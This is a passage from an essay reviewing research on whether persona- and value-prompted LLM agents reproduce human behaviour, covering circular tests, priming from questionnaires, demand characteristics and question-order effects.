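An irrelevant detail in the prompt can change the effect a researcher is trying to measure. In another experiment, agents chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and the prompt stated that the brochure colours were random. Changing the persona from cautious to risk-seeking raised the share of agents choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and by 69.5 points when it was muted. Brochure colour therefore changed the measured effect of risk preference by 25.5 points, though most of this difference came from three of the five models.

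Ren and colleagues traced the unwanted influence to the point where the model compares the options and draws on the description of risk attitudes. Blocking all access to that description at this point reduced the unwanted shift by 72% to 88%, but the model needs the same access to make choices that are about risk. When the researchers blocked only a fifth of the relevant connections, the average shift fell from 0.33 to 0.10, but the persona's intended effect also fell by about half. Neither instructions to keep unrelated preferences fixed nor long life stories reliably helped.

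The study tested attitudes to risk and time instead of Schwartz's values, and it had no human comparison. But the concern it raises applies to any experiment that varies a value and attributes the result to that value. An agent described as benevolent might give away 5 dollars because the description also made it more trusting or less interested in money.

### The programmer who always goes to the gym

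*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of rigidity in an everyday decision. A different group built the simulated town. GPT-4o plays an IT professional with a score of 0.9 for self-direction and a lower one for hedonism. The character has spent the day debugging, has eaten chips and a heavy burger, and feels groggy and stressed. The options are the gym, a late meal, sleep or a bar with friends.

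The researchers raised hedonism from 0.2 to 0.6 and ran 100 trials. GPT-4o chose the gym almost every time up to 0.5 and 93% of the time at 0.6. They think many independent-minded people would rest after such a day, and that the model gives too much weight to the dominant value.

That is plausible, but the example is only an illustration, as they acknowledge. No real people faced the choice. Self-direction also scored higher than hedonism in every trial, so the example can't show what happens when hedonism scores higher. And GPT-4o might choose the gym for any tired programmer, since exercise is standard health advice. A run without the value scores would have shown whether the profile or the model's default preferences produced the choice.

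### Searching for the most fitting action

Zhang and colleagues draw their main evidence from CVABench, which holds 1.1 million records of what 15,571 people did. The records are Yelp reviews, Reddit comments and visits logged on Foursquare. An agent receives a person's history and current situation and produces the next review, comment or visit. A separate tool then infers values from the behaviour of both the agents and the people, so the two groups can be compared.

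Some of the agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, reasoned about their assigned values before acting. In each round, each of these agents generated two more possible actions, scored every candidate by how well it satisfied the values, and kept the best.

| Rounds of reasoning | Spread of values, compared with people | How much more extreme the averages were (scale from −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107% | 0.01 |
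| 1 | 76% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.08 |
| 8 | 51% | 0.09 |

More reasoning made the agents more alike and pushed their average values towards the ends of the scale. The loss of variety is more striking, because the averages shifted by only 0.09 on a scale two points long. The paper calls the spread a standard deviation in one place and a variance in another, so exactly how much it fell is uncertain. The change also differed greatly between values, and after eight rounds the spread was 1% of the human figure for benevolence but 126% for conformity.

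The researchers attribute the result to biases in the model, which reduce a value to a caricature. The procedure probably contributes too. After eight rounds, an agent has considered 17 actions and kept the one that expresses its values most strongly. An agent dividing $10 might think of giving $4, then $5, then $8, and if it is looking for the most benevolent amount, it will choose the highest. People don't usually search for the action that best displays their values. The finding therefore applies more to this kind of search than to reasoning in general. In the VALDI study, which had no such search, reasoning slightly weakened the link between values and advice in most models.

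Zhang and colleagues propose generating actions and judging their fit in separate steps. A small language model trained on the real records suggests several actions, and a *value verifier*, also trained on those records, chooses among them. To train the verifier, the researchers ranked candidate actions by how closely their wording resembled what the person had really written or done. The verifier therefore learns to favour what someone with these values would do in this situation, which may be much less dramatic than the action that best expresses the values.

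For users left out of training, the full system predicted the right star rating 47% of the time, compared with 43% for the same small model trained without a verifier. It predicted the type of place visited next 32% of the time, compared with 23%. The average spread of values was within about 1% of the human figure, but this may hide errors that cancel out. Errors did cancel out for a simpler role-playing agent in the same study, whose spread averaged 110% of the human figure but ranged from 25% for benevolence to 251% for achievement.

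### When perfect agreement is a bad sign

Rigid agents can go unnoticed because of how researchers grade them. Researchers often give a second language model the profile and the agent's behaviour and ask it to rate how well they fit. Zhang and colleagues argue that this grader has learned the same stereotypes as the agent, so it may give high marks to an absurdly aggressive reply because the character is supposed to be irritable. They don't measure this effect. Part of the problem would remain even if the grader had no stereotypes.

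Suppose a grader checks whether agents with high benevolence and low power share the 10 dollars. If all of them do, they score 100%. Only 87% of Schwartz's students with that profile cooperated, so the grader would score real people lower than the agents meant to simulate them. Researchers can test a grader for this flaw by mixing real people's choices with the agents' and comparing their scores.

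Replacing the profile with the choices of real individuals doesn't fully solve the problem. If 87% of people with a profile share, an agent that always shares will match a randomly chosen one of them 87% of the time. An agent that shares with a probability of 87%, exactly as the group does, will match less often:

*0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.77*

The agent that reproduces the group's behaviour scores ten points lower on individual accuracy than the rigid agent, which leaves out the minority's behaviour. The rigid agent is therefore better for predicting what one person will do, but worse for simulating a realistic population. Researchers need to test the spread of behaviour as well as individual accuracy.

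Agents in a simulated population should act in line with a profile as often as people who have that profile do. In this example that rate is 87%, so agents that share 100% of the time are as far off as agents that share 74% of the time. The 87% figure is imprecise, because only about 30 of Schwartz's students had the profile, and a larger sample could plausibly have given anything from 70% to 96%.

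## Why showing the profile at decision time can make the test circular

Even if an agent's choices match those of people with its profile, including the right share of exceptions, it isn't clear why the agent chose as it did, because the profile was part of the decision input.

A test is *circular* when the prompt already supplies the answer that the researcher then counts as evidence. For the 10-dollar choice, the argument has four premises:

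1. The researcher writes in the prompt that the agent prizes benevolence.
2. One of the options is recognisably the benevolent one.
3. A model can pick that option just by matching its meaning to the description.
4. The researcher counts this choice as evidence that values guide the agent's behaviour.

If all four are true, the agent would share the money whether or not a value guides it. A value, meaning a systematic pattern in a model's responses, should also affect choices whose wording doesn't resemble the profile, while matching works only when there is a resemblance. A grader that sees both the profile and the choice will approve of the match because of that same resemblance.

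The strength of the evidence can be written as a ratio:

*strength = P(agent shares, if a value guides it) ÷ P(agent shares, if it only matches words)*

If an agent guided by a value and one that matches words would both share 95% of the time, the ratio of those rates is 1. Seeing an agent share is then no evidence of which kind it is, even after a thousand runs. But if the wording doesn't hint at the value, the value-guided agent might help 80% of the time and the word-matching agent 40%. The ratio is then 2, so one helpful choice doubles the odds that the agent is guided by a value.

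Failing a circular test is more informative than passing it. An agent that keeps the money despite such a prompt is neither acting on the value nor following the description. Passing can still show that the profile has some effect, if agents without it choose differently, but it doesn't show whether the agent is acting on the value or just following the description.

### When the words don't settle the choice

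An agent might have to book a meeting for 8:30 or 11:00 when an earlier email mentions that a colleague takes a child to school at 8:30. Neither time is labelled as considerate, so the premise that one option is recognisably benevolent doesn't hold. The model has to connect the email to the choice of time itself, and making such connections is a large part of being considerate.

Rewording the options is often not enough to hide the value. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes a version of the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire reworded to weaken the clues to each item's value. A method based on text similarity identified the right value for 78% of the original items but 43% of the reworded ones. Language models' performance dropped much less, from an F1 of 0.70 to 0.63.

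The same study found that training models to follow instructions made their answers depend more on the value an item was about. This effect was smaller for the reworded items in all four comparisons, though chance would produce that pattern one time in 16. The training that gets a model to play a character may therefore also make it better at matching options to a profile.

Conflicts between values undermine a different premise, that the model can settle the choice by matching an option to the profile. If a profile gives benevolence and achievement equal weight and each option serves one of them, both options match. Numerical scores can make the test circular again, because the model can pick the option that fits the highest score. GPT-4o may have done this with the programmer who always went to the gym.

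Attaching a cost to the option that matches the profile can also make matching insufficient, but only if something pulls the model away from that option, and losing hypothetical money may not. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, had models divide money according to instructions such as caring only about fairness. A later version of the paper includes a game in which either the other player gets 800 and the agent 200, or both get nothing. Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek failed to choose the equal option, in which both get nothing, when told to care only about fairness, although agents in these games otherwise followed their instructions almost perfectly. All the human players in the original experiment took the money. A default preference against throwing money away was apparently stronger than the instruction, so following the instruction in a game like this would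 have been stronger evidence that it shaped the decision.

### Feeding a model its own beliefs

A study of the Trust Game allows a direct comparison because the researchers ran it first without the answer in the decision input and then with it. In the game, a player receives 10 dollars and sends any part of it to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust.

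Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, had three models play the sender as 50 different personas. These had demographic details and randomly assigned levels of personality traits such as openness, but no value profiles. Before the game, the researchers asked each model how it expected groups of people to differ, for example whether older people are more trusting than younger ones. They then ranked the groups by how much the personas sent and calculated Spearman's correlation between the expected and actual rankings. The medians over nine attributes were:

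| Question asked beforehand | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups trust more, without mentioning the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Which groups trust more, with the rules of the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game beforehand did not make the models more consistent. When asked for dollar amounts, they also predicted much larger differences between groups than their personas later produced. Their predictions put the share of variation explained by openness about 55 percentage points too high.

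The researchers next added beliefs to the role-play prompt. An agent with low openness now read that people with high openness are more trusting than those with moderate openness, who are more trusting than those with low openness. The prompt already included an instruction to base the decision on the persona. In one condition, the beliefs were the ones the model had given earlier. In two others, the researchers altered the rankings so that they correlated with the originals at only 0.80 or 0.20. This table shows how well the transfers matched the beliefs in the prompt, with the result without any added beliefs for comparison:

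| Beliefs added to the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered by the researchers | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered by the researchers | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score rose from 0.40 to 1.00 when it was shown its own beliefs before deciding. If those beliefs had already been guiding its transfers, repeating them should have changed little. The gain came from the added text, and the researchers scored the transfers against that same text, so the 1.00 shows that the model can apply a ranking it has just read. A disposition would have to appear without the reminder. An agent's questionnaire answers could have the same effect as the reminder if they stay in the conversation while it decides.

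The other results show that putting the answer in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will pass the test. Gemma's consistency fell to zero when it read its own beliefs. When the beliefs were slightly altered, an agent that followed the prompt would have scored 1.00, and one that kept to the original ranking would have scored about 0.80. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.14, which fits neither. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that assumptions a model acquired in training may be hard to override with a prompt.

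Noise is another possible explanation. US citizenship has only two groups, so its correlation must be either 1 or −1, and an attribute with three levels, such as openness, can take only four values without ties. A median of nine such numbers can jump when a few groups swap ranks. Consistency also varied with the starting amount. When it rose from 10 to 100 dollars, Gemma's average consistency fell from 0.50 to −0.14, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The paper nevertheless describes consistency as relatively stable across amounts.

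In a final experiment, models playing a single persona forecast their own transfers over six rounds, and the forecasts usually became less accurate for later rounds. Some of the errors may come from misunderstanding the game. If a partner never returns more than 3 dollars, sending 1 dollar and sending 3 dollars both bring back 3, so sending 1 is better. In one published example, the model expected to send 3 dollars in each of the first four rounds and said in two of them that this would maximise the return.

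### Naming the experiment

A model can also infer the expected answer by recognising which experiment it is in. Psychologists call clues to a study's purpose *demand characteristics*. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) points out that psychologists usually hide a study's exact purpose from human participants to avoid this problem, but a language model may work it out and adapt its answers. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which sets out standards for simulated societies, reports that newer models recognise experiments more often. It also cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the expected effect appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

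Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested five classic psychological effects with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. Each had a textbook version and a version with invented content that the model was unlikely to have memorised. These are the textbook results for four of the effects in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without a persona:

| Effect | Measure | Not named | Named | People |
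|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Share who repeat a group's obviously wrong answer | 0% | 83% | 37% |
| Framing | Extra preference for the safe option when the wording is about gains instead of losses | 2 points | 62 points | 50 points |
| Anchoring | Pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate (0 to 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | Extra willingness to continue a failing project after investing in it | 0 points | 0 points | 35 points |

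Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity task, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it often stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead. Two Llama models almost never conformed, even when the prompt named the experiment.

With invented content, conformity fell to 39% but the framing effect grew to 79 points, so memorised results can't be the whole explanation. The model may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and applied this to a new case. Anchoring depended instead on what the model knew about the quantities. When they were invented, its estimates were close to the arbitrary number whether or not Bose named the experiment. But that number was the only information available, so using it may have been sensible.

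Some agents also had a one-sentence persona. The agreeable one "values group harmony highly", and the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". With the experiment named, the agreeable sentence raised conformity from 83% to 97% in gpt-oss-120B and from almost nothing to 46% in Llama 3.3 70B. The disagreeable sentence eliminated conformity in all three models. In another experiment, someone asked the agent for a favour that required some sacrifice, sometimes after doing the agent a favour. Agreeable agents complied 100% of the time and disagreeable ones about 0%, whether or not they had received a favour. Because the persona determined the answer, the experiment could no longer measure reciprocity.

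Bose calls these "prompt-directive effects", meaning effects of a particular instruction, because the personas' wording overlaps with the behaviour being scored. Describing an agent as comfortable disagreeing with others comes close to telling it not to follow the group. "Greatly values power" has the same problem when one option is to take control. Bose plans to test personas with different wording, which should show how much of the effect depends on this overlap.

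Matching words doesn't explain every effect of the persona sentences. When the prompt named the experiment, the disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect to −32 points, although its description doesn't mention risk. Perhaps an agent that likes to disagree does the opposite of what the experiment is known to show. But even when the prompt didn't name the experiment, disagreeable agents took the safe option only about half the time, while agents without a persona nearly always took it.

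Personas also affected how much data there was to analyse, because they changed how often the model refused. When Bose named the experiment and used the textbook groups in a task about dividing points between groups, gpt-oss-120B refused 24% of the time without a persona and about 2% with either persona.

Bose tested conformity on more than one model but everything else on just one, and used a single scenario for each version of a task. The exact figures may not hold for other models or scenarios, but they show how easily a prompt can produce a textbook result.

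### Wording from another questionnaire

One way to reduce the overlap is to describe the value in different words from those used in the test. Rozen and colleagues did this with what they call the "Value Anchor" prompt. They took the phrases describing each priority from one questionnaire, the Best–Worst Refined Values scale, and scored the agents on another, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. The amount of overlap that remains varies considerably between values:

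| Value | Phrase in the prompt | Item the agent rates (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Security of society | "living in a safe and stable society" | Having a strong state that can defend its citizens |
| Independent thought | "developing your own original ideas and opinions" | Forming one's views independently |
| Care for close people | "helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close" | Taking care of people one is close to |
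| Not upsetting others | "making sure you never upset or annoy others" | Never annoying anyone |

In the last row, the agent is practically rating its own prompt, so a high score is very weak evidence. Its scores on the other 18 values are better evidence because the prompt doesn't mention them. On average, these scores fell with distance from the anchored value around Schwartz's circle and were lowest on the opposite side. This pattern was similar in all the models except Gemma 2 9B.

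Rozen and colleagues also compared maps of how values relate to one another in agents and in people. A score of 0 would mean that the maps are identical. The Value Anchor prompt scored between 0.10 and 0.23, depending on the model and its settings. Prompts that gave only a person's title and surname scored between 0.12 and 0.71, and prompts without a persona scored between 0.42 and 0.92.

Rewording the values is only a partial remedy. It prevents the model from copying phrases, but models can still recognise a reworded value. A model that has learned which values go together can also fill in the other 18 from a single phrase. This ability is real and useful for simulating people, but the agents only rated themselves and made no decisions. Keeping value information out of the decision is a more thorough remedy, though it also has drawbacks.

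### Preferences on a card

Experimental economists have long assigned preferences to their subjects, and their results generally aren't considered circular. Econlib's *Experimental Economics* describes a market in which each of five sellers gets a card with a production cost from $10 to $18, and each of five buyers gets one with a resale value from $14 to $22. Horton compares giving a model a persona to handing a subject such a card. If researchers can assign preferences to human subjects this way, it is hard to see why they shouldn't give a model a value profile.

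Assigning traits also has a practical justification. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, language models checked experimental prompts for unnecessary steering and often flagged assigned personality traits, but human experts considered these traits necessary for a realistic and varied population. A simulation whose agents all have the same default preferences would be a poor model of a society.

However, people given an economist's card have a financial reason to act on it. Smith (1976) set out the theory behind the method, *induced value theory*, in *Experimental economics*, and it concerns "suitably motivated" people. A buyer in Smith's experiments can claim real money from the experimenter for each unit bought. Smith argues that without this right, the buyer would have no more motivation than an investor buying Chrysler shares that gave no claim to the company's earnings or assets. A persona gives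 the model no such claim. The model follows the persona because developers train models to follow instructions, so the fact that it does is evidence of that training.

The cards also leave open the result the economist wants to study. In Econlib's example, supply and demand meet at 16 dollars. No trader can work this out from their own card, so the experiment can test whether trading brings the price there. It would be circular to give a buyer a card with a value of 22 dollars and then present the buyer's willingness to pay 20 as a discovery. Telling an agent that it cares only about fairness and then reporting that it chose the equal split is much closer to the circular case.

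Horton acknowledges that economists distrust simulations in which the researcher is "both judge and jury", programming the agents and then observing what they do. He answers that the language model, not the researcher, determines how an agent behaves. This is a good answer when the instructions leave the model some choice, but in the simplest games they leave almost none, because the model can calculate which option is fairest or pays it most.

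The later version of Horton's paper also uses the cards in a test that isn't circular, because the prompts didn't contain people's choices in the games used for testing. The paper combined agents that cared about fairness, total payoff or their own payoff in the proportions that best reproduced human choices in six simple games. The mixture then played more complicated games, in which a selfish player might have to choose between a certain 500 and a move that could bring 800 or nothing, depending on the other player. It predicted human choices in these games with a mean squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for agents with no persona. That corresponds to a typical error of about 31 percentage points instead of 43, which is still large. The paper says it would be too strong to conclude that people really are mixtures of these three types.

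Assigning preferences is therefore a good way to test *controllability*, or whether an agent follows its description. A researcher who needs generous and selfish agents for a simulated market should check that they behave accordingly, and near-perfect obedience is then a success. *Psychological realism* is a separate question about whether people who hold a value would make the same choices. If an agent whose profile lists benevolence gives away 5 dollars, the researcher learns that the agent followed its profile, but would need data from people to learn whether benevolent people would give that amount.

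## How asking about values changes later choices

Asking an agent what it values before it divides the 10 dollars puts values into the input for its decision, even if the researcher assigned none. If the questions change how much it gives, that is *reactivity*, a change in behaviour caused by measuring. The agent might give more than it otherwise would, or it might give an amount that fits its answers more closely. The second effect is worse for a study of whether values predict actions.

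### Questions that change what people do

Psychologists call the human version the *question-behaviour effect*. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, describe a study in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who later reported exercising from 14% to 26%. To compare such studies, researchers use the standardised difference:

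*d = (average of those asked − average of those not asked) ÷ standard deviation*

Across 116 published tests, the average effect was small (d = 0.24). It was larger for students and for behaviours that are easy and socially desirable. Sharing hypothetical money with a stranger is both easy and socially desirable.

Stricter evidence points to an even smaller effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with over 100,000 participants and found a difference of 0.06. The difference was −0.02 in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the other 37. There were also signs that trials without an effect had often gone unpublished. At least for health behaviour, asking people questions hardly changes what they do on average.

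But asking about values can change people's choices without changing the average. If the questions make generous people give more and selfish people give less, the average gift can stay the same while the correlation between values and gifts rises. *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement* (Feldman and Lynch, 1988) named this kind of problem. A question leads people to form or recall an opinion, which they then use in later answers and choices, so asking it makes the measure better at predicting behaviour. Wood and colleagues cite studies that fit this account, in which questions made people with a negative attitude to a behaviour less likely to do it.

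Self-generated validity is hard to measure in people because nobody knows the intentions of those who were never asked. In *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) used data from surveyed consumers to estimate what both surveyed and unsurveyed consumers had intended before the survey. The correlation between these estimated intentions and purchases was on average 58% higher among the surveyed consumers. If the same held for values, a correlation of 0.20 among people who weren't asked about their values would correspond to about 0.32 among people who had just filled in a questionnaire.

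### Bringing a value to mind

A values questionnaire may bring a relevant value to mind even if it doesn't ask about the coming choice. *Motivated decision-making*, a set of six studies by Verplanken and Holland (2002), tested whether such a reminder can change a decision. When an unrelated task reminded people of environmental values, they gave more weight to environmental information and made greener consumer choices, for example between televisions, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. By this account, a questionnaire should affect only people who already hold a value, which would again raise the correlation between values and choices.

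The experiment closest to the 10-dollar example is in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009). Each student memorised and sorted one of three sets of words, which were benevolence values such as "helpful" and "forgiving", achievement values, or foods. The students then did a word puzzle, and the experimenter asked them to volunteer for further research without pay. Those who had sorted benevolence words offered more time than those who had sorted foods (d of about 1.2, calculated from the published means). Those who had sorted achievement words offered less time and found more words in the puzzle. Both results fit the theory, because benevolence and achievement lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

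A d of 1.2 is hard to believe. *On Priming Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues) found an average of about 0.35 over 133 studies of how incidental words affect behaviour, and Maio's groups had only about 36 students each. In another of Maio's experiments, words for self-direction and security shifted students' curiosity in opposite directions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. *Priming Behavior* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports a moderate effect overall, but *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* says few topics in behavioural research are more controversial. Reminding people of a value probably pushes some choices towards it, but by much less than Maio's figures imply.

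### A questionnaire that stays in the conversation

People only partly remember their answers to a questionnaire, but a language model's answers stay word for word in the input it uses to make a decision. Starting a new conversation removes them completely if the system has no memory between conversations. Researchers can therefore run the same agent with and without the questionnaire in its input, whereas Chandon and colleagues had to estimate what unsurveyed people intended. The questionnaire and decision share one conversation in a *same-session* design and run independently in a *separate-session* design.

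Kocielnik and colleagues made this comparison with 11 models and four tasks. One task was the card game that measures risk-taking. The others measured sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias, meaning stereotyped associations that a sorting test can reveal. The models also filled in one of two kinds of questionnaire. One was the Big Five inventory, which covers broad personality traits such as caution. The other was based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an act from a person's intention, and the intention from their attitude, perceived social pressure and sense of control. Its items named the behaviour in the task and covered, for example, the intention to turn cards over carefully in the card game.

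No prompt told the models to be consistent, and the decision task didn't refer to the questionnaire. To get variation within each model, the researchers changed the random seed, the temperature and the wording of the general instructions. They also used questionnaires about opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and pursuing gains. This gave about 54 observations for each model and task. In another condition, the models answered as 30 different characters, which gave 60 observations.

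The table shows how strongly the specific self-reports correlated with behaviour. It uses attitude for honesty and intention for the other tasks.

| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Separate sessions with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

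In the same session, the link between what models said they would do and what they did averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, which is within the range for intentions and behaviour in people. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but mostly remained for honesty. A researcher who had run only the same-session design could have concluded that models know what they will do.

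The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models reporting a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. That reading is generous to the theory, but the presence of the questionnaire doesn't explain the reversal, since the figures barely changed between designs.

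### Common cause or priming

Kocielnik and colleagues offer two explanations for a match between a model's self-report and its behaviour. With *common-cause coupling*, something stable in the model, such as a tendency acquired in training, shapes both. With *context priming*, the self-report affects the behaviour because it is still in the conversation. Only common-cause coupling can produce a match when the self-report and the behaviour come from separate sessions.

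To see which applied, the researchers checked how well each measure agreed with itself across the two designs:

| Task | Self-reports | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, models described themselves in much the same way in both designs, but their behaviour in one didn't carry over to the other, and in Qwen 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 it nearly reversed (a correlation of about −0.9). This is strong evidence of priming. Implicit bias was nearly the same in both designs, which suggests it comes from training. The risk-taking result is harder to interpret because the questionnaire answers were too unreliable to predict much. The questionnaire came first in both designs, yet the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.23.

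Separate sessions don't rule out every trivial reason for a match, because both conversations had the same general instructions and settings. In a study of assigned values, both would also contain the profile, so a match could come from the model following the same description twice.

The results differed considerably between models. Averaged over tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive correlation between reported values and choices when the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions. Compared with sessions where the questionnaire was visible, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and from 0.72 to −0.14 for Qwen 235B. It rose from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama, so a visible questionnaire can apparently also interfere with a link that exists without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to do the opposite of what it had reported even with its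 own answers in view (a correlation of −0.53).

With personas, no model regained a link between self-reports and behaviour that it had lost when the two were measured in separate sessions, and for honesty the link became weaker. The two models that had kept a positive correlation without personas also kept one with them, though a weaker one. Personas did make self-reports more stable across sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task, and more varied in half of them.

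The study measured intentions and traits, so we can only infer what it implies for values, and its two questionnaires support different inferences. The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, even in the same session, where the best correlations for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking were 0.06 to 0.07. Values questionnaires are about as broad as the Big Five, so leaving one in the conversation might have little effect. But a values item like "wants to help the people around them" is much closer to a decision about sharing money than a trait item like "is cautious" is to most of these tasks. The risk of priming probably depends on how obviously the items relate to the choice.

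### The effect of a single Yes or No

In the same-session design, both the questions and the model's answers remain in the conversation, and either could influence the decision. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt whichever policy the questions described, so the wording alone may have been enough to change the decision. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated the effect of the answer by keeping the questions the same and changing a single word.

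The experiment covered 22 open-weight models and 120 subjects, including activities, foods, animals and social groups. The model plays a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey. It gets a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and Armstrong inserts either Yes or No as its answer. It then gets another question about chess. The measure is based on log-odds, which turn a probability *p* into a number that can be any size:

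*log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))*

*coupling = log-odds of a second Yes after a first Yes − log-odds of a second Yes after a first No*

Suppose the log-odds of a second Yes are −0.5 after a No and 0.5 after a Yes. The coupling is the difference, 1, and it raises the probability of a second Yes from 38% to 62%. The same coupling has little effect when one answer is already nearly certain, because raising the log-odds from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.3%. In most cases, Armstrong's instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) gave one answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked it alone. Even so, changing the first answer shifted the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

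In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, answering Yes to the first question made a Yes to the second less likely for more than half of the question pairs. Such answers can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But the content of the questions can't fully explain the pattern, because in the three models without instruction tuning, a first Yes usually made a second Yes more likely on the same questions.

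Armstrong also located the effect inside the models. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers at an inserted No from those at an inserted Yes gives what Armstrong calls a *commitment direction* for that question. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more strongly an answer to one pulled the answer to the other the same way. Directions for different topics also shared a large component. When Armstrong fixed the model's activity along this component at an average value, removing the information it carried about the first answer, at most 17% of the coupling between answers remained in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left at least 75%.

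This is causal evidence that the earlier answer affects the later one through a specific and fairly simple signal, the shared direction. That signal seems to carry part of a general leaning towards Yes or No as well as a record of commitment, because removing it also changed answers to questions asked alone. Even when the removal was designed to limit side effects, two small Qwen3 models kept their original answers to only 60% and 66% of those questions.

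The general instructions can reverse the effect of a first answer on a second. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely for 12% of pairs when the model played a survey respondent, and for 81% when it played a helpful assistant. Two personas could therefore react in opposite ways to the same questionnaire.

Because Armstrong inserted the first answers, some contradicted what the model would have chosen. An agent that fills in its own questionnaire will mostly give answers it was already inclined to give, and a rating from 1 to 6 may affect later choices differently than a Yes or No. The questions about chess and food also involve less conflict of interest than a choice between benevolence and 10 dollars.

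### When the order of questions changes

If earlier answers affect later ones, question order should matter, as it does for people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026; a different Kang from the one behind *From Values to Opinions*) cites a 1997 Gallup poll on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When the Clinton question came first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. When the Gore question came first, 57% said yes for Clinton and 68% for Gore. Gore therefore led by 18 points in answers to the first question and by 3 points in answers to the second.

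One figure hardly changed. The share of people who gave different answers about the two men was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. A similar regularity holds approximately across 72 datasets of human answers, and researchers call it the *QQ equality*:

*q = P(answers differ when A comes first) − P(answers differ when B comes first) ≈ 0*

Kang tested whether it also holds for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that reacted differently to Armstrong's two sets of instructions. In 13 of 18 question pairs, q was further from zero than Kang's limit of 0.02. The order sometimes reversed an answer completely. For one question, the probability of a Yes rose by 99 percentage points when it came second instead of first, compared with shifts of 7 and 8 points in the Gallup poll.

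Giving the model a persona did not make its answers more like a population's. Kang had it answer eight of the question pairs as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll. For one pair, q went from −0.01 without the persona to −1.00 with it. At −1.00, the two answers agreed in one question order and differed in the other almost every time.

These shifts are so large because the model nearly always gave one answer almost all of the probability. In 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the answers Kang measured had a probability above 99%, and the same was true of seven of the eight pairs with the persona. Undecided people can move a poll by a few points, but a model with such extreme probabilities either keeps its answer or reverses it. If 1,000 agents run on such a model and read the questions in the same order, they may all reverse together, and the large sample will only make the result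 look more precise.

Like order, the arbitrary labels on the options affected the results. Swapping the letters A and B changed q for one pair from −0.56 to 0.92. For four of the 13 pairs with lettered options, the equality held under only one of the two labellings. Kang tested one small model on few questions, so the study can't establish how common such reversals are. But the results suggest that a researcher who puts a values questionnaire before a decision should try more than one order and labelling before attributing the decision to the values.

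### Questions that disturb what they measure

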